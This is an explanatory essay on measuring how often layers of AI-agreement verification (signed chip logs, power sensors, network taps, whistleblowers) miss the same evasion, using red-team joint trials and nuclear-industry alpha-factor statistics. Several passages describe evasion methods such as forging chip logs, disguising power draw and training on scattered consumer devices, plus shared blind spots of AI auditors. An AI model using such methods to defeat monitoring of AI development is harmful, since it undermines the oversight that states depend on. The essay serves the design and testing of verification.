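# Estimating dependence between AI verification layers from joint red-team tests

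## What is dependence between verification layers, and why use red teams to measure it?

Verification is how each party to an international agreement checks whether the others are keeping to it. In nuclear arms control, the tools have included inspectors, surveillance cameras and reconnaissance flights. An agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) might cap the computing power used to train a model, or require safety tests before a company deploys one. Checking such rules means finding out what the specialised chips in a data centre have been doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. They thought nearly all the approaches they surveyed needed years of research before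 anyone could use them. Political interest has grown since then. On 28 July 2026, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that every verification tool is imperfect, so states will often have to use several together. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds such tools, also wants technical checks to be used alongside intelligence work, whistleblowers and audits. How much protection these layers give together depends on whether an evasion that gets past one tends to get past the next. This tendency, called dependence, is easy to overlook because each layer can look good on its own.

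### Six layers and what they have in common

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), proposes a detailed version of the stack with six layers. In the first, security features inside the AI chips could make the chips keep a signed log of what they ran. One such feature is secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. Two more layers use separate devices. Network taps copy a sample of the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors record physical quantities such as power draw. Inspectors can compare either record with the work that the operator declared. The other three layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the intelligence services of the states involved.

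In that paper, a layer is a full set of mechanisms, one for each thing an inspector has to establish, such as that declared workloads are genuine and that no hidden data centre exists. Each layer could therefore in principle verify compliance alone. For calculating probabilities, it is enough to define a layer as one verification mechanism that can flag a violation without the others. A layer misses when it fails to flag an evasion attempt that it should have flagged, and a joint miss occurs when two or more layers miss the same attempt.

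Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", but they describe exceptions. If a violator could train a model on thousands of scattered consumer devices, the on-chip layer and both off-chip layers would all be weakened, because all three rely on monitoring AI chips. Automating AI engineering would weaken the personnel layers as a group by leaving fewer staff who know about the work. A violator could get much the same effect today by confining the work to a small, well-vetted team. Network taps placed further from the chips capture less of the traffic, and Baker and colleagues treat them more as a supplement to re-running declared workloads than as a guarantee on their own.

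Other links are less obvious. The paper suggests using security cameras to protect both the chips and the verification equipment from tampering, so anyone who defeated the cameras would be closer to defeating several layers. It also considers using AI agents as auditors for the technical layers. If the same underlying model analysed the chip logs and the power readings, both layers would have its blind spots. The 2026 paper *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* argues that coincident failure is worse with shared foundation models than it was with separately written programs, because systems built on the same model share a component by construction.

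Two layers could also miss the same attempts less often than independence predicts. To defeat the on-chip layer, a state might need people to find hardware flaws, tamper with chips or slip an altered design into a factory, and Baker and colleagues point out that each of those people is a possible whistleblower. People could therefore be unusually likely to notice an attempt capable of fooling the chips.

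It is hard to settle by argument which of these effects dominates for a given pair of layers. A red-team exercise, in which one team plays the violator and tries to defeat the checks, could help. Baker and colleagues list red teaming of developed proposals among the work still to be done. They would schedule it after the first pilot programmes and before mass manufacture, and find attackers through a standards-agency competition or from intelligence agencies. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes one such effort in preparation, in which an independent team would attack several mechanisms in combination.

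### What dependence costs

Harack and colleagues give the standard calculation for what they call parallel verification. If a violator has a 20% chance of getting past one mechanism and a 5% chance of getting past another, the chance of getting past both is 20% × 5%, or 1%. They state that this assumes the two mechanisms are fully independent.

If two layers, A and B, each miss 10% of attempts and their misses are independent, the joint miss probability is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If B instead misses half of the attempts that A misses, the joint miss probability is 10% × 50%, or 5%. Five times as many violations then get through, even though each layer still misses 10% of attempts on its own.

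Two quantities describe the change. The *conditional miss probability* is the probability that layer B misses an attempt, given that layer A has missed it; here it is 50%. The *dependence ratio* is the joint miss probability divided by the product of the layers' separate miss probabilities:

dependence ratio = P(A and B both miss) / [P(A misses) × P(B misses)]

In the example, the ratio is 5% / 1% = 5. Dividing the conditional miss probability by B's overall miss probability gives the same answer, 50% / 10% = 5. The ratio is 1 when the layers are independent and below 1 when fooling one layer makes getting caught by the other more likely.

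The ratio has a maximum because two layers cannot jointly miss more attempts than the better one misses alone. For the pair in Harack and colleagues, the joint miss rate can therefore be at most 5%. At that point the 20% layer adds nothing, since it catches no attempt that the other misses. The maximum ratio is higher for more reliable layers. Two layers that each miss 1% of attempts would jointly miss 0.01% if they were independent and 1% if their misses coincided completely, a ratio of 100. So the more reliable the individual layers are, the more the stack's advertised strength depends on the assumption that they are independent.

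Layers can be dependent even if they share no part, such as a camera or a supplier, because differences between attempts can also produce dependence. Suppose that 80% of attempts are clumsy and both layers catch all of them. The other 20% are skilful, and each layer misses half of those, independently of the other. Each layer then misses 10% of all attempts. Both miss a quarter of the skilful ones, which is 5% of the total, as in the example above. Only skilful attempts get past A, so B's chance of missing an attempt that A missed is 50% rather than 10%. This is a latent class model, in which outcomes are independent within each hidden class and the hidden classes account for the association between them, as Hammond, van der Heijden and Smith (2023) explain in *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures*.

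If a red team in this example made only skilful attempts, each layer would miss 50% of them and the pair would miss 25%. The dependence ratio would be exactly 1, even though a quarter of the attempts got through. The ratio therefore depends on the mix of attempts as well as on the layers, and it means little without the miss probabilities beside it.

### The outcome that nobody records

An attempt against two layers can end in one of four ways. The table shows how many of 1,000 attempts would end each way, on average, in the two versions of the 10% example. The numbers are invented for illustration.

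| Outcome | Independent layers | B misses half of what A misses | Visible in real operation? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Both miss | 10 | 50 | No |
| Only A misses | 90 | 50 | Yes, because B flags it |
| Only B misses | 90 | 50 | Yes, because A flags it |
| Neither misses | 810 | 850 | Yes |

The top row matters most, but in real operation it is blank because nobody records a violation that every layer misses. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, quotes Amrom Katz on the same difficulty in the Cold War: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". An inspectorate cannot find the top row by subtraction either, because it does not know the total number of attempts.

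Demographers have long dealt with this gap, since they often have to estimate a population from incomplete lists. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies such methods to deaths in the Gaza conflict, explains that researchers observe only people who appear on at least one list and have to extrapolate to those who appear on none. The classic two-list estimate does this by assuming that the lists are independent. For verification layers, a flag corresponds to an entry on a list, and the estimated number of violations that both layers missed is the number that only A missed times the number that only B missed, divided by the number that neither missed.

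For the first column of the table, the recipe gives 90 × 90 / 810 = 10, which is correct. For the second, it gives 50 × 50 / 850, or about 3, although 50 violations went undetected. The inspectorate would also underestimate each layer's miss rate. In the second column, layer B flags 900 violations, and A missed 50 of those, so the inspectorate would estimate A's miss rate at 5.6% when the true rate is 10%. More years of the same records would not help, because they would also omit every violation that both layers missed.

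A red team can fill in the blank because it has a log of every attempt it made, including those nobody noticed. All four rows and the total are then known. Here, a *trial* is one evasion attempt whose outcome the team records at every layer it reaches, and a *campaign* is a planned set of trials against the same layers. The log doesn't establish that a real violator would make the same mixture of attempts, and the example of clumsy and skilful evasions shows that the mixture can greatly affect the dependence between layers.

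### Separate tests and joint tests

Red teams that test each layer separately can't fill in the table. In the simplest programme, one team would run 1,000 attempts against layer A, another would run a separate 1,000 against layer B, and each would report how many its layer missed. Both teams would report about 100 misses whichever column of the table above described the stack. Their reports would give the total for each layer (statisticians call these totals the margins) but not how the misses overlap, so a stack that lets through 10 attempts in 1,000 would get the same test results as one that lets through 50.

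Hammond and colleagues give a milder example in their paper on simulating such tables. They fix the margins at 70% and 80%, which can stand for the shares of attempts that two layers flag. If the layers are independent, then out of 1,000 attempts both flag 560, only the first flags 140, only the second flags 240 and neither flags 60. They then impose an odds ratio of 2. The odds ratio is another measure of association, and a value of 2 means that the odds of the second layer flagging an attempt are twice as high when the first has flagged it as when the first has missed it. The four counts become 584.8, 115.2, 215.2 and 84.8. The margins are unchanged, but joint misses rise by about two-fifths. Their method can produce a table with any odds ratio while holding the margins fixed, so testing the layers separately cannot determine the association, however precisely it measures the margins.

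A joint test runs the same evasion attempt against both layers and records both results. The layers can examine the attempt at different times, as long as the log links both outcomes to it. The attempt must be a complete evasion operation. If a team only tests forged chip logs on a laboratory bench, the test involves no accomplices and draws no suspicious amount of power, so success against the on-chip layer reveals little about whether sensors or whistleblowers would have detected the full operation. This requirement makes joint tests harder to arrange, because all the layers must be monitoring the same hardware and the red team must have permission to attack the whole system.

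It also wastes trials, because the conditional miss probability depends only on those that layer A misses. If A misses 10% of trials, a campaign of 100 yields about ten relevant cases, and a better layer A would leave even fewer.

### Learning from ten cases

Suppose a red team runs 100 trials against A and B together. A misses ten of them, and B also misses five of those ten. (These numbers, like those in the table, are invented.) The raw estimate of the conditional miss probability is five out of ten, or 50%, but with so few cases, chance could easily have made it much too high or too low. Bayesian statistics addresses this by starting with a stated opinion and revising it by a fixed rule as results come in.

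The *prior* is the analyst's opinion before the campaign, expressed as probabilities over all the possible values of q, the conditional miss probability. The beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a convenient family of priors for a quantity between 0 and 1, and its average is a / (a + b). An analyst who leans towards independence and knows that B misses 10% of attempts overall might choose Beta(1, 9). Its average is 10%, and it puts a probability of about 61% on q being 10% or lower. The 1 and the 9 act like imaginary earlier cases, one that B missed and nine that B flagged, so the prior carries about as much weight as ten real observations.

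The *likelihood* measures how well each candidate value of q predicts the results. If q were 10%, the chance of B missing exactly five out of ten cases would be about 0.15%. If q were 50%, it would be about 25%. The results therefore favour 50% over 10% by more than 160 to 1. These figures come from the binomial distribution, in which the probability of x misses in n cases is proportional to q^x × (1 − q)^(n − x). The formula assumes that the cases are independent draws with the same q, so it would fit poorly if the red team had found one good trick and used it five times.

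The *posterior*, or revised opinion, is the prior multiplied by the likelihood at every value of q and rescaled so that the total probability is 1. With a beta prior, this reduces to adding the five misses to the first number and the five flags to the second, so Beta(1, 9) becomes Beta(6, 14). The average of the posterior is 6/20, or 30%. Ninety per cent of its probability lies between roughly 15% and 48%, and the probability that q is 10% or lower has dropped from 61% to less than 1%.

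If we take A's own miss probability as 10%, the revised estimate of the joint miss probability is 10% × 30%, or 3%, and the dependence ratio is about 3. Ten cases were enough to make independence look very doubtful, but not to estimate the strength of the dependence precisely, since the 90% range for q corresponds to ratios from about 1.5 to 4.8. The result also still depends heavily on the starting opinion. An analyst who began with Beta(1, 1), which treats every value of q as equally plausible, would finish with Beta(6, 6) and an average of 50%.

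With two layers, there is one conditional probability to estimate this way. Six layers can flag or miss an attempt in 64 combinations, and no red-team campaign of realistic size could estimate the probability of each. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the same problem with rare joint failures of reactor components, and it uses a shorter list of quantities called alpha factors. These are the fractions of failure events in which exactly one component fails, exactly two fail, and so on.

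## How does the NRC update common-cause estimates from sparse data?

Nuclear plants install many safety components in interchangeable groups, such as a pair of emergency diesel generators or a set of four cooling pumps. Usually one member fails alone, perhaps from a worn part. Occasionally a single cause, such as an error in a maintenance procedure used on every pump, disables several together. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) maintains a database of these common-cause failures for the NRC and estimates alpha factors from it. For many component types the database holds very few joint failures, so INL combines each type's own record with a prior drawn from the whole industry.

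### Alpha factors and the updating rule

Suppose a group has m components and its record contains N failure events, with exactly k components failing in n_k of them. The alpha factor α_k is the underlying fraction of failure events in which exactly k components fail. The factors α_1 to α_m add up to 1, so a group of six has only five separate numbers to estimate. Five are enough because the model treats the components as interchangeable, so that any two of the six are as likely to fail together as any other two. That assumption is reasonable for identical pumps but much harder to justify for a chip log and a whistleblower programme.

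The likelihood is the multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two kinds of outcome. If the events are independent draws with the same alpha factors, the probability of the record is proportional to

α_1^(n_1) × α_2^(n_2) × … × α_m^(n_m)

The matching prior is the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution in the same way. Its density is proportional to

α_1^(s·t_1 − 1) × α_2^(s·t_2 − 1) × … × α_m^(s·t_m − 1)

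where t_k is the prior mean of α_k and s is the *prior weight*, the number of failure events at which the data count as much as the prior. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Dirichlet distribution, with n_k + s·t_k in place of s·t_k. The posterior mean of α_k is

(n_k + s·t_k) / (N + s) = [N / (N + s)] × (n_k / N) + [s / (N + s)] × t_k

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the observed fraction and the prior mean. When N equals s, the estimate lies halfway between them. When N is ten times s, the observed fraction gets ten elevenths of the weight. For a single alpha factor, the prior reduces to Beta(s·t_k, s·(1 − t_k)), and updating it means adding counts, as in the ten-case example above.

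*Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) works through a real case, the failure of motor-driven pumps to start. For pumps in pairs, the database gave the equivalent of 462.4 failure events, of which 7.25 involved both pumps. (The counts are fractional because analysts spread ambiguous events over several counts and convert events from groups of other sizes.) The raw estimate of α_2 is 7.25 / 462.4, or 0.0157. The prior then in use had a mean of 0.041 and a weight of 10.7, and the posterior mean was 0.0162. Although the prior mean was more than twice the observed fraction, it barely affected the result because the prior had only about 2% of the total weight.

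### From alpha factors to failure probabilities

An alpha factor describes what happens once a component has failed. To estimate how often a whole group fails, an analyst also needs Q, the total probability that a given component fails when it is needed.

Take 1,000 failure events in a two-pump group with α_2 = 0.02. Both pumps fail in 20 events and one pump fails alone in 980, which by symmetry means 490 for each pump. Pump A therefore fails in 510 events, and pump B fails with it in 20 of them, or 3.9%. In symbols, A fails in a fraction (1 − α_2)/2 + α_2 of the events, which equals (1 + α_2)/2, so

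P(both fail) = [2α_2 / (1 + α_2)] × Q

The factor in brackets is the probability that one component has failed, given that the other has. For two verification layers with equal miss rates, it is the conditional miss probability. This holds in the invented table of 1,000 evasion attempts. In the independent column, both layers missed 10 of the 190 attempts that at least one missed, so α_2 is 0.053 and the formula gives 10%. In the other column, both missed 50 of 150, so α_2 is 0.33 and the formula gives 50%.

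So α_2 is above zero even for independent layers. For two pumps that each fail on one demand in a thousand, coincidence alone would produce an α_2 of about 0.0005, which is so small that reactor analysts can attribute nearly every joint failure to a shared cause. Two layers that each miss 10% of attempts would have an α_2 of about 0.05 even if they were independent. Anyone applying the model to verification has to compare α_2 with that baseline before treating it as evidence of a common cause.

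For a larger group, the probability that one particular set of k components fails and the rest survive is

[k·α_k / (C(m−1, k−1) × (α_1 + 2α_2 + … + m·α_m))] × Q

where C(m−1, k−1) is the number of ways of choosing the other k − 1 failed components from the remaining m − 1. For the failure of the whole group, that number is 1 and the factor becomes m·α_m / (α_1 + 2α_2 + … + m·α_m). These formulas suit groups whose components the plant tests together, and staggered testing requires a different conversion.

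### How INL built the generic priors

The updating rule still needs values for t_k and s. INL had been using industry-wide priors for about two decades without publishing the full procedure, and Ma and colleagues thought a 2010 white paper might be the best surviving account of it. They found that INL's software still contained the 2005 priors, although INL had been printing a newer set from 2007 in its reports. They repeated the procedure, with some changes, on records from 1997 to 2015.

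They selected all common-cause events in groups of 2 to 16 components except "setpoint" failures, in which an instrument's trigger value drifts out of tolerance. This gave 268 common-cause events and about 7,493 independent failures. In 56 of the common-cause events, the failure was complete, meaning that one shared cause clearly disabled every component in the group at the same time. The other 212 were partial because some components survived or were only degraded, or because it was doubtful that the failures shared a cause or happened at the same time.

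The events came from groups of many sizes, and INL wanted the prior for each size to use all the events. Analysts therefore convert, or map, each partial event to every other group size. To map an event to a smaller group, they count the possible subgroups. If two of four pumps failed, a plant with only two pumps might have had any of six pairs. One pair contains both failed pumps, four contain exactly one, and one contains neither. For groups of two, the event therefore counts as one sixth of a joint failure and four sixths of a single failure.

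Mapping failure data to a larger group requires an assumption about whether the additional components would have failed too. INL uses a parameter ρ, the probability that each component fails under a shared stress that is not certain to disable the whole group. With ρ = 0.5, the failure of both pumps in a pair counts as half a failure of all three pumps in a group of three, and a quarter of a failure of all four in a group of four. The figure for four pumps would be 0.64 with ρ = 0.8 and 0.04 with ρ = 0.2.

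In 2003 INL lowered its recommended maximum for ρ from 0.85 to 0.50 because it judged the old value far too pessimistic. The prior mean for all eight components failing in a group of eight fell from about 0.009 in the late-1990s priors to 0.00014 in the 2003 set. The two sets also drew on different years of data, so the change in ρ may not explain the whole drop, but the drop shows how loosely the records constrain the figures for large groups. Ma and colleagues also found mistakes in the table of mapping formulas that the NRC had published for its analysts.

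For groups of two, the mapped partial events amounted to 115.6 single failures and 31.2 joint failures.

INL also adjusts the count of independent failures for group size, because a larger group has more components that can fail alone. It multiplies the total by the group size and divides by the average group size, which was 5.231. For groups of two this gives 7,492.8 × 2 / 5.231, or about 2,865. The records do not give the group size for independent failures, so INL uses the average for groups that had common-cause events. Ma and colleagues accept that this is usually the wrong average. If the right one were 4, for example, α_2 for pairs would be about 0.016 instead of 0.0205.

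Complete failures get separate treatment, probably because mapping would invent too many of them. There were 34 in groups of two, and mapping the other 22 down from larger groups would have raised the count to 56. INL instead uses binomial regression, which fits a smooth curve to the proportion of events that were complete at each group size. Ma and colleagues could not reproduce the fit in the 2010 white paper with the standard curve, so they adopted one that Atwood suggested:

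ln[P / (1 − P)] = a + b(1 − e^(−m))

P is the proportion of common-cause events in groups of size m that are complete, and a and b are the regression coefficients. For groups of two, the curve predicts that 51% of the 61 events are complete, or 31.1 events, close to the 34 observed. The fit is poor for groups of four, where the curve predicts 10.8 complete events and the database contains two.

Adding the pieces for groups of two gives 31.2 + 31.1 = 62.3 joint failures and 2,864.6 + 115.6 = 2,980.2 single failures. The mean of α_2 is 62.3 / 3,042.5, or 0.0205. Half of those 62.3 joint failures come from the fitted curve.

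### From 3,042 events to a weight of 23

In the final step, INL keeps the mean from these counts but discards nearly all of their weight of 3,042. If INL used the counts directly as a prior, it would be assuming that every type of pump, valve and generator had almost exactly the same alpha factors, and almost no record for a single type could change the estimate.

INL builds the prior from constrained noninformative distributions, which express as much uncertainty as possible for a given mean. A program called CalcPrior fits one to each alpha factor and combines the results into a single Dirichlet prior for each group size. For two components, α_2 follows Beta(0.469, 22.4), which has a mean of 0.0205. The prior's weight is about 23, less than 1% of the weight of the original counts.

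The table gives the prior means from Ma and colleagues for small groups. The last column puts those means into the conversion formula.

| Components in group | α_1 | α_2 | α_3 | α_4 | Prior weight s | If one has failed, chance that all have |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.9795 | 0.0205 | – | – | 23 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.9809 | 0.0144 | 0.0047 | – | 59 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 0.9795 | 0.0136 | 0.0043 | 0.0025 | 93 | 1.0% |

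If pumps failed independently on one demand in a thousand, each additional pump would make it a thousand times less likely that they all fail. With these priors, a third pump reduces that probability by a factor of about three, and a fourth reduces it by less than a third.

The weights of 23, 59 and 93 come mostly from the fitting method, rather than from measured variation in alpha factors between kinds of equipment. For a small mean, the constrained noninformative beta distribution has a first parameter close to one half, so its weight is roughly 0.5 divided by the mean. For α_2 in groups of two, that is 0.5 / 0.0205, or about 24. A rarer kind of joint failure therefore gets a heavier prior, even without evidence that its frequency is similar across components.

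The prior for pairs is also very skewed. Its median is about 0.009, less than half its mean, and its 95th percentile is about 0.08, so most component types probably have a very small α_2, and a minority may have a fairly large one.

### Updating on a small record

In an invented example, a type of pump that is always installed in pairs has had 12 failure events, and both pumps failed in one of them. The raw estimate of α_2 is 1/12, or 0.083. Adding the counts to the generic prior turns Beta(0.469, 22.4) into Beta(1.469, 33.4), with a mean of 1.469 / 34.9, or 0.042. The data have 12 / 34.9 of the weight, about a third, so the estimate stays closer to the prior mean. The conversion formula then gives about an 8% chance that the second pump has failed if the first has, up from 4% before the update.

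If the pumps had never failed together in those 12 events, the posterior mean would have been 0.013, so one event makes a threefold difference. The original record also leaves a wide range, with 90% of the posterior probability between about 0.005 and 0.11.

*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) reports that only five American plants with pressurised-water reactors have two or more turbine-driven pumps for auxiliary feedwater, a backup water supply to the steam generators. Those pumps had no common-cause events and at most one independent failure from 2006 to 2020, so the published estimates for them are the same as the prior or very close to it. Ma and Kvarfordt suggest that an analyst could instead use the estimates for other turbine-driven pumps, or for all components pooled. An earlier version of the update mistakenly included plants with a single turbine-driven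 pump, where two such pumps cannot fail together.

The 2020 update uses data from 2006 to 2020, while the generic priors use data from 1997 to 2015, so events from 2006 to 2015 appear in both. This counts the same evidence twice, which Bayesian updating strictly doesn't allow. The effect is probably small here because the prior keeps so little of the original events' weight, but a method that kept more would have to separate the two periods.

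### Narrower priors and separate causes

A generic prior combines components that behave differently. In recent years INL has built separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers (which keep debris out of water systems), generators and everything else. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prior means are about 40–70% lower than the generic ones for pumps and generators, 20–100% higher for valves, and two or three times as high for strainers. The posterior estimates usually differ less because they also use each component's own record.

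The records can be split by cause as well as by component. The NRC's reason for wanting this is that it often has to judge how serious a particular mistake was. If a maintenance error disables one pump, inspectors want to know how likely the same kind of error was to disable the other, and a generic alpha factor also reflects design faults, bad weather and worn parts. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, proposed a way of treating causes separately, and the NRC later settled on a version called the causal alpha factor method. It uses five groups of causes:

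- component: wear and other faults inside the component itself
- design: errors in design, manufacture or construction
- environment: heat, debris, vibration and similar stresses
- human: accidents, poor maintenance and wrong or neglected procedures
- other: unknown causes, and failures that begin in other equipment

The definition is the same as before, except that it counts only failures from one cause. For cause i,

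α_(k,i) = n_(k,i) / n_(t,i)

where n_(k,i) is the number of failure events from cause i that involve exactly k components and n_(t,i) is the number of all failure events from cause i. A second quantity, γ_i, is the share of all failure events that cause i accounts for. Weighting each causal alpha factor by its γ_i and adding them up gives back the ordinary alpha factor. Because each cause has its own prior, the sum no longer matches exactly after Bayesian updating, so INL rescales the results to restore the match.

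For pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the ordinary α_2 is 0.0107. This is a weighted average of five causal values, three of which exceed it: 0.0152 for design, 0.0194 for human causes and 0.0347 for environment. An environmental failure in one of these pumps is thus about three times as likely to be a joint failure as a pump failure in general.

The same division by cause would be natural for verification layers, since a shared supplier, a corrupt official and a common AI model would lead to joint misses in quite different ways. But it leaves less data for estimating each cause. Ma and colleagues consider the causal estimates more uncertain than those from component-specific priors, partly because each causal prior mixes dissimilar components and failure modes. They prefer the component-specific set for the NRC's standard plant models and planned to use it in the next update,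 scheduled for 2026 with data from 2011 to 2025.

Alpha factors cover only the shared causes that the plant model does not represent explicitly. If one digital controller operates several pumps, for example, its failure stops all of them, and Ma and colleagues would include that link in the model itself. Similarly, a security camera that protects two verification layers would be a separate component in the model, and the alpha factors would describe any remaining dependence.

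It is also unclear whether a group should span more than one reactor. INL collects events separately for each reactor, but some risk models include joint failures of diesel generators across reactors on one site. Ma and colleagues report a concern that the existing alpha factors are too pessimistic for such groups, since equipment at different reactors probably has less in common. INL plans a limited study of the question.

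All these refinements rely on the same shrinking supply of events. The database contains 164 common-cause events for 1997–2001, about 33 a year, and 13 for 2017–2020, about three a year. Complete failures fell from five a year to one every two years. The decline is good for reactor safety, but Ma and colleagues warn that estimation will become steadily harder and may require a new method.

### When the prior supplies most of the answer

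The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research organisation, led the July 2026 *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*. In it, Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) object that INL divides the records by component, failure mode, plant system and then cause, until many subdivisions contain hardly any failures. The prior dominates the posterior in those subdivisions, so the estimates depend more on the choice of prior, the mapping to larger groups and analysts' judgements about individual events than on how the equipment has performed.

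The cause labels are also unreliable. Each event can have only one, although failures often have several causes. The review repeats an example from the NRC's guidance in which a pump fails because humidity from a steam leak reached its controls through a cabinet that maintenance staff had not sealed. An analyst could defensibly assign this failure to either the environment or the human cause group. In one common-cause event, the database lists a manufacturing error as the cause of the whole event but wear as the cause of one of its three component failures.

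Uneven investigation can also distort the numbers. The "unknown" label covers two common-cause events and about 438 independent failures, which makes failures from unknown causes look very unlikely to be joint. Wishart and colleagues suspect that this reflects how the failures were coded rather than how the equipment behaves, possibly because analysts spend more time finding the cause when several components fail together.

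Wishart and colleagues report that about a quarter of the entries in the causal dataset have an *error factor* above 20, some 13% above 100, and 5% above 10,000. They do not define the term, but in risk assessment it usually means the 95th percentile of a distribution divided by its median, so with an error factor of 20 the true value could plausibly be 20 times the central estimate. They would treat any alpha factor with an error factor above 20 as undetermined and remove it from the dataset. If a model needs a value, they would obtain one another way, such as through structured expert judgement.

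Such large ratios can come from the prior alone. INL's generic prior for α_2 in pairs has an error factor of about 9. For α_3 in groups of three, the prior is Beta(0.277, 58.8), with a median of about 0.001, a 95th percentile of about 0.022 and an error factor of about 22. The generic prior therefore exceeds the review's limit before anyone adds data. When the first parameter of a beta distribution is far below 1, most of the probability lies extremely close to zero, so the median is tiny and the ratio is very large.

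More data do not necessarily lower the error factor. Suppose that a group of three components then has 500 failure events, each involving only one component. The distribution becomes Beta(0.277, 558.8), and its 95th percentile falls from 0.022 to about 0.0023. The median falls by nearly the same proportion, so the error factor stays at about 22, even though the analyst can now be almost certain that triple failures make up less than 1% of failure events.

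The review's limit is therefore a sensible warning against relying on the mean of such a distribution, because the mean depends heavily on the prior. But it does not justify discarding the entry, since someone who only needs to show that joint failures are rare can still use the upper percentile. Similarly, a red-team campaign that recorded many single misses and no joint ones would give its analysts a useful upper bound on α_2 but very little idea of its actual value.

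## How can red-team outcomes be entered into the model?

Red-team results are harder to count than pump failures in a reactor, because an evasion operation can last for weeks and give every layer many chances to detect something. Campaign organisers therefore have to choose a unit of counting before they can enter the results into the alpha-factor model or any other.

### What counts as one trial

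Suppose layer A is a log signed by the AI chips and layer B is a set of power sensors. A red team tries to train an undeclared model on declared hardware, so it forges log entries, disguises the power draw and runs the job. The whole operation is one trial, including any rehearsal that a layer could have detected. At the end, each layer has either flagged the operation or missed it.

If the team counted every forged entry or every hour of training as a separate trial, it would have thousands of outcomes, but most would only repeat the result of a single plan, and the analyst would become far too confident. Counting small variations on one successful trick as separate trials has the same effect, so the team should at least mark in the log which trials belong to the same family.

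The organisers also have to decide in advance what counts as a flag. For example, they might require an alert within 30 days after training begins that is serious enough to trigger an inspection. If the power sensors produce such an alert in one month out of ten regardless of what the operator is doing, they will catch about a tenth of month-long attempts by chance. These catches are real, because an inspection would still follow, but they make the miss rate hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

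Some attempts go around a layer. If the red team trained its model on thousands of scattered consumer devices, the chip logs and power sensors would record nothing unusual. An analyst should count this as a miss by both layers if the agreement relies on them to rule out hidden computing, as the RAND proposal does. Marking them "not reached" and dropping the trial would remove one of the clearest shared weaknesses from the data. "Not reached" should cover only outcomes that the exercise itself prevented, for instance because the organisers stopped a trial early.

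Even with good rules, people will disagree about some cases. At INL, according to Ma and colleagues, two analysts review every common-cause event, a risk analyst then checks the results for consistency, and outside experts usually make a final review. Ma and colleagues still consider the classification partly a matter of engineering judgement. In a red-team campaign, whoever codes layer B should also not know what happened at layer A. A coder who knows that the chip log missed an attempt may be more likely to dismiss a faint alert from the power sensors, and the data would then show a dependence that came from the coder.

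### What the fully caught trials contribute

Suppose that a campaign of 60 trials against these two layers ends as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | B misses | B flags | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A misses | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| A flags | 4 | 47 | 51 |
| Total | 7 | 53 | 60 |

In 13 of the 60 trials, at least one layer missed the attempt, and these 13 trials are the failure events. Three of them were joint misses, so the observed α_2 is 3/13, or 0.23. The 47 trials that both layers caught do not enter this calculation, because alpha factors describe only failure events. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, follow components through time, and the periods without any failure affect only their estimate of each component's total failure rate. The 47 trials likewise affect only the estimate of each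 layer's total miss rate, which is 9/60, or 15%, for A and 7/60, or about 12%, for B.

The number of fully caught trials is essential for judging dependence. If A and B were independent, the expected number of joint misses would be 9 × 7 / 60, or 1.05. The campaign recorded three, so the observed dependence ratio is 3 / 1.05, or about 2.9. A second campaign with the same 13 failure events but 947 fully caught trials instead of 47 would have the same α_2 of 0.23. But each layer would miss less than 1% of attempts, the expected number of joint misses under independence would be only about 0.07, and the dependence ratio would be about 46.

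A log that contains only failures could have come from either campaign, which is one reason to record every trial in full. Selective recording also introduces biases.

### How often two layers miss by coincidence

The baseline for α_2 under independence follows directly from the definition. If two layers each miss a fraction p of attempts, and their misses are independent, then both miss with probability p². Exactly one misses with probability 2p(1 − p). Adding these gives the probability of a failure event, 2p − p², or p(2 − p), so

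α_2 = p² / [p(2 − p)] = p / (2 − p)

For small p this is about half of p. For layers with different miss rates, p_A and p_B, the same reasoning gives p_A·p_B / (p_A + p_B − p_A·p_B). In the 60-trial campaign, that baseline is 0.07.

The next table compares the baseline with INL's current prior for pairs of reactor components, which has a mean α_2 of 0.0205. The conversion formula for pairs turns that mean into a conditional miss probability of 4.0%. An analyst who borrowed this prior would be assuming a dependence ratio of 4.0% divided by the layers' miss rate.

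| Miss rate of each layer | α_2 if the layers are independent | Dependence ratio if α_2 is 0.0205 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 40 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 4 |
| 4% | 0.020 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.053 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 0.111 | 0.2 |

An α_2 of 0.0205 represents very strong dependence for equipment that fails once in a thousand demands, but for two layers that each miss 10% of attempts, it means that both miss the same attempt less than half as often as chance would predict. An analyst who borrowed the prior to be cautious about common causes would instead be assuming that each layer tends to catch attempts that the other misses.

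An older prior would not help. Ma and colleagues list five earlier versions, whose means for pairs run from 0.0175 to 0.047, all below the 0.053 that independent layers with 10% miss rates would produce. For three such layers, independence would give an α_2 of about 0.10 and an α_3 of about 0.0037, whereas the current prior means for groups of three are 0.0144 and 0.0047. The borrowed prior would thus make double misses much rarer than chance and triple misses somewhat more common.

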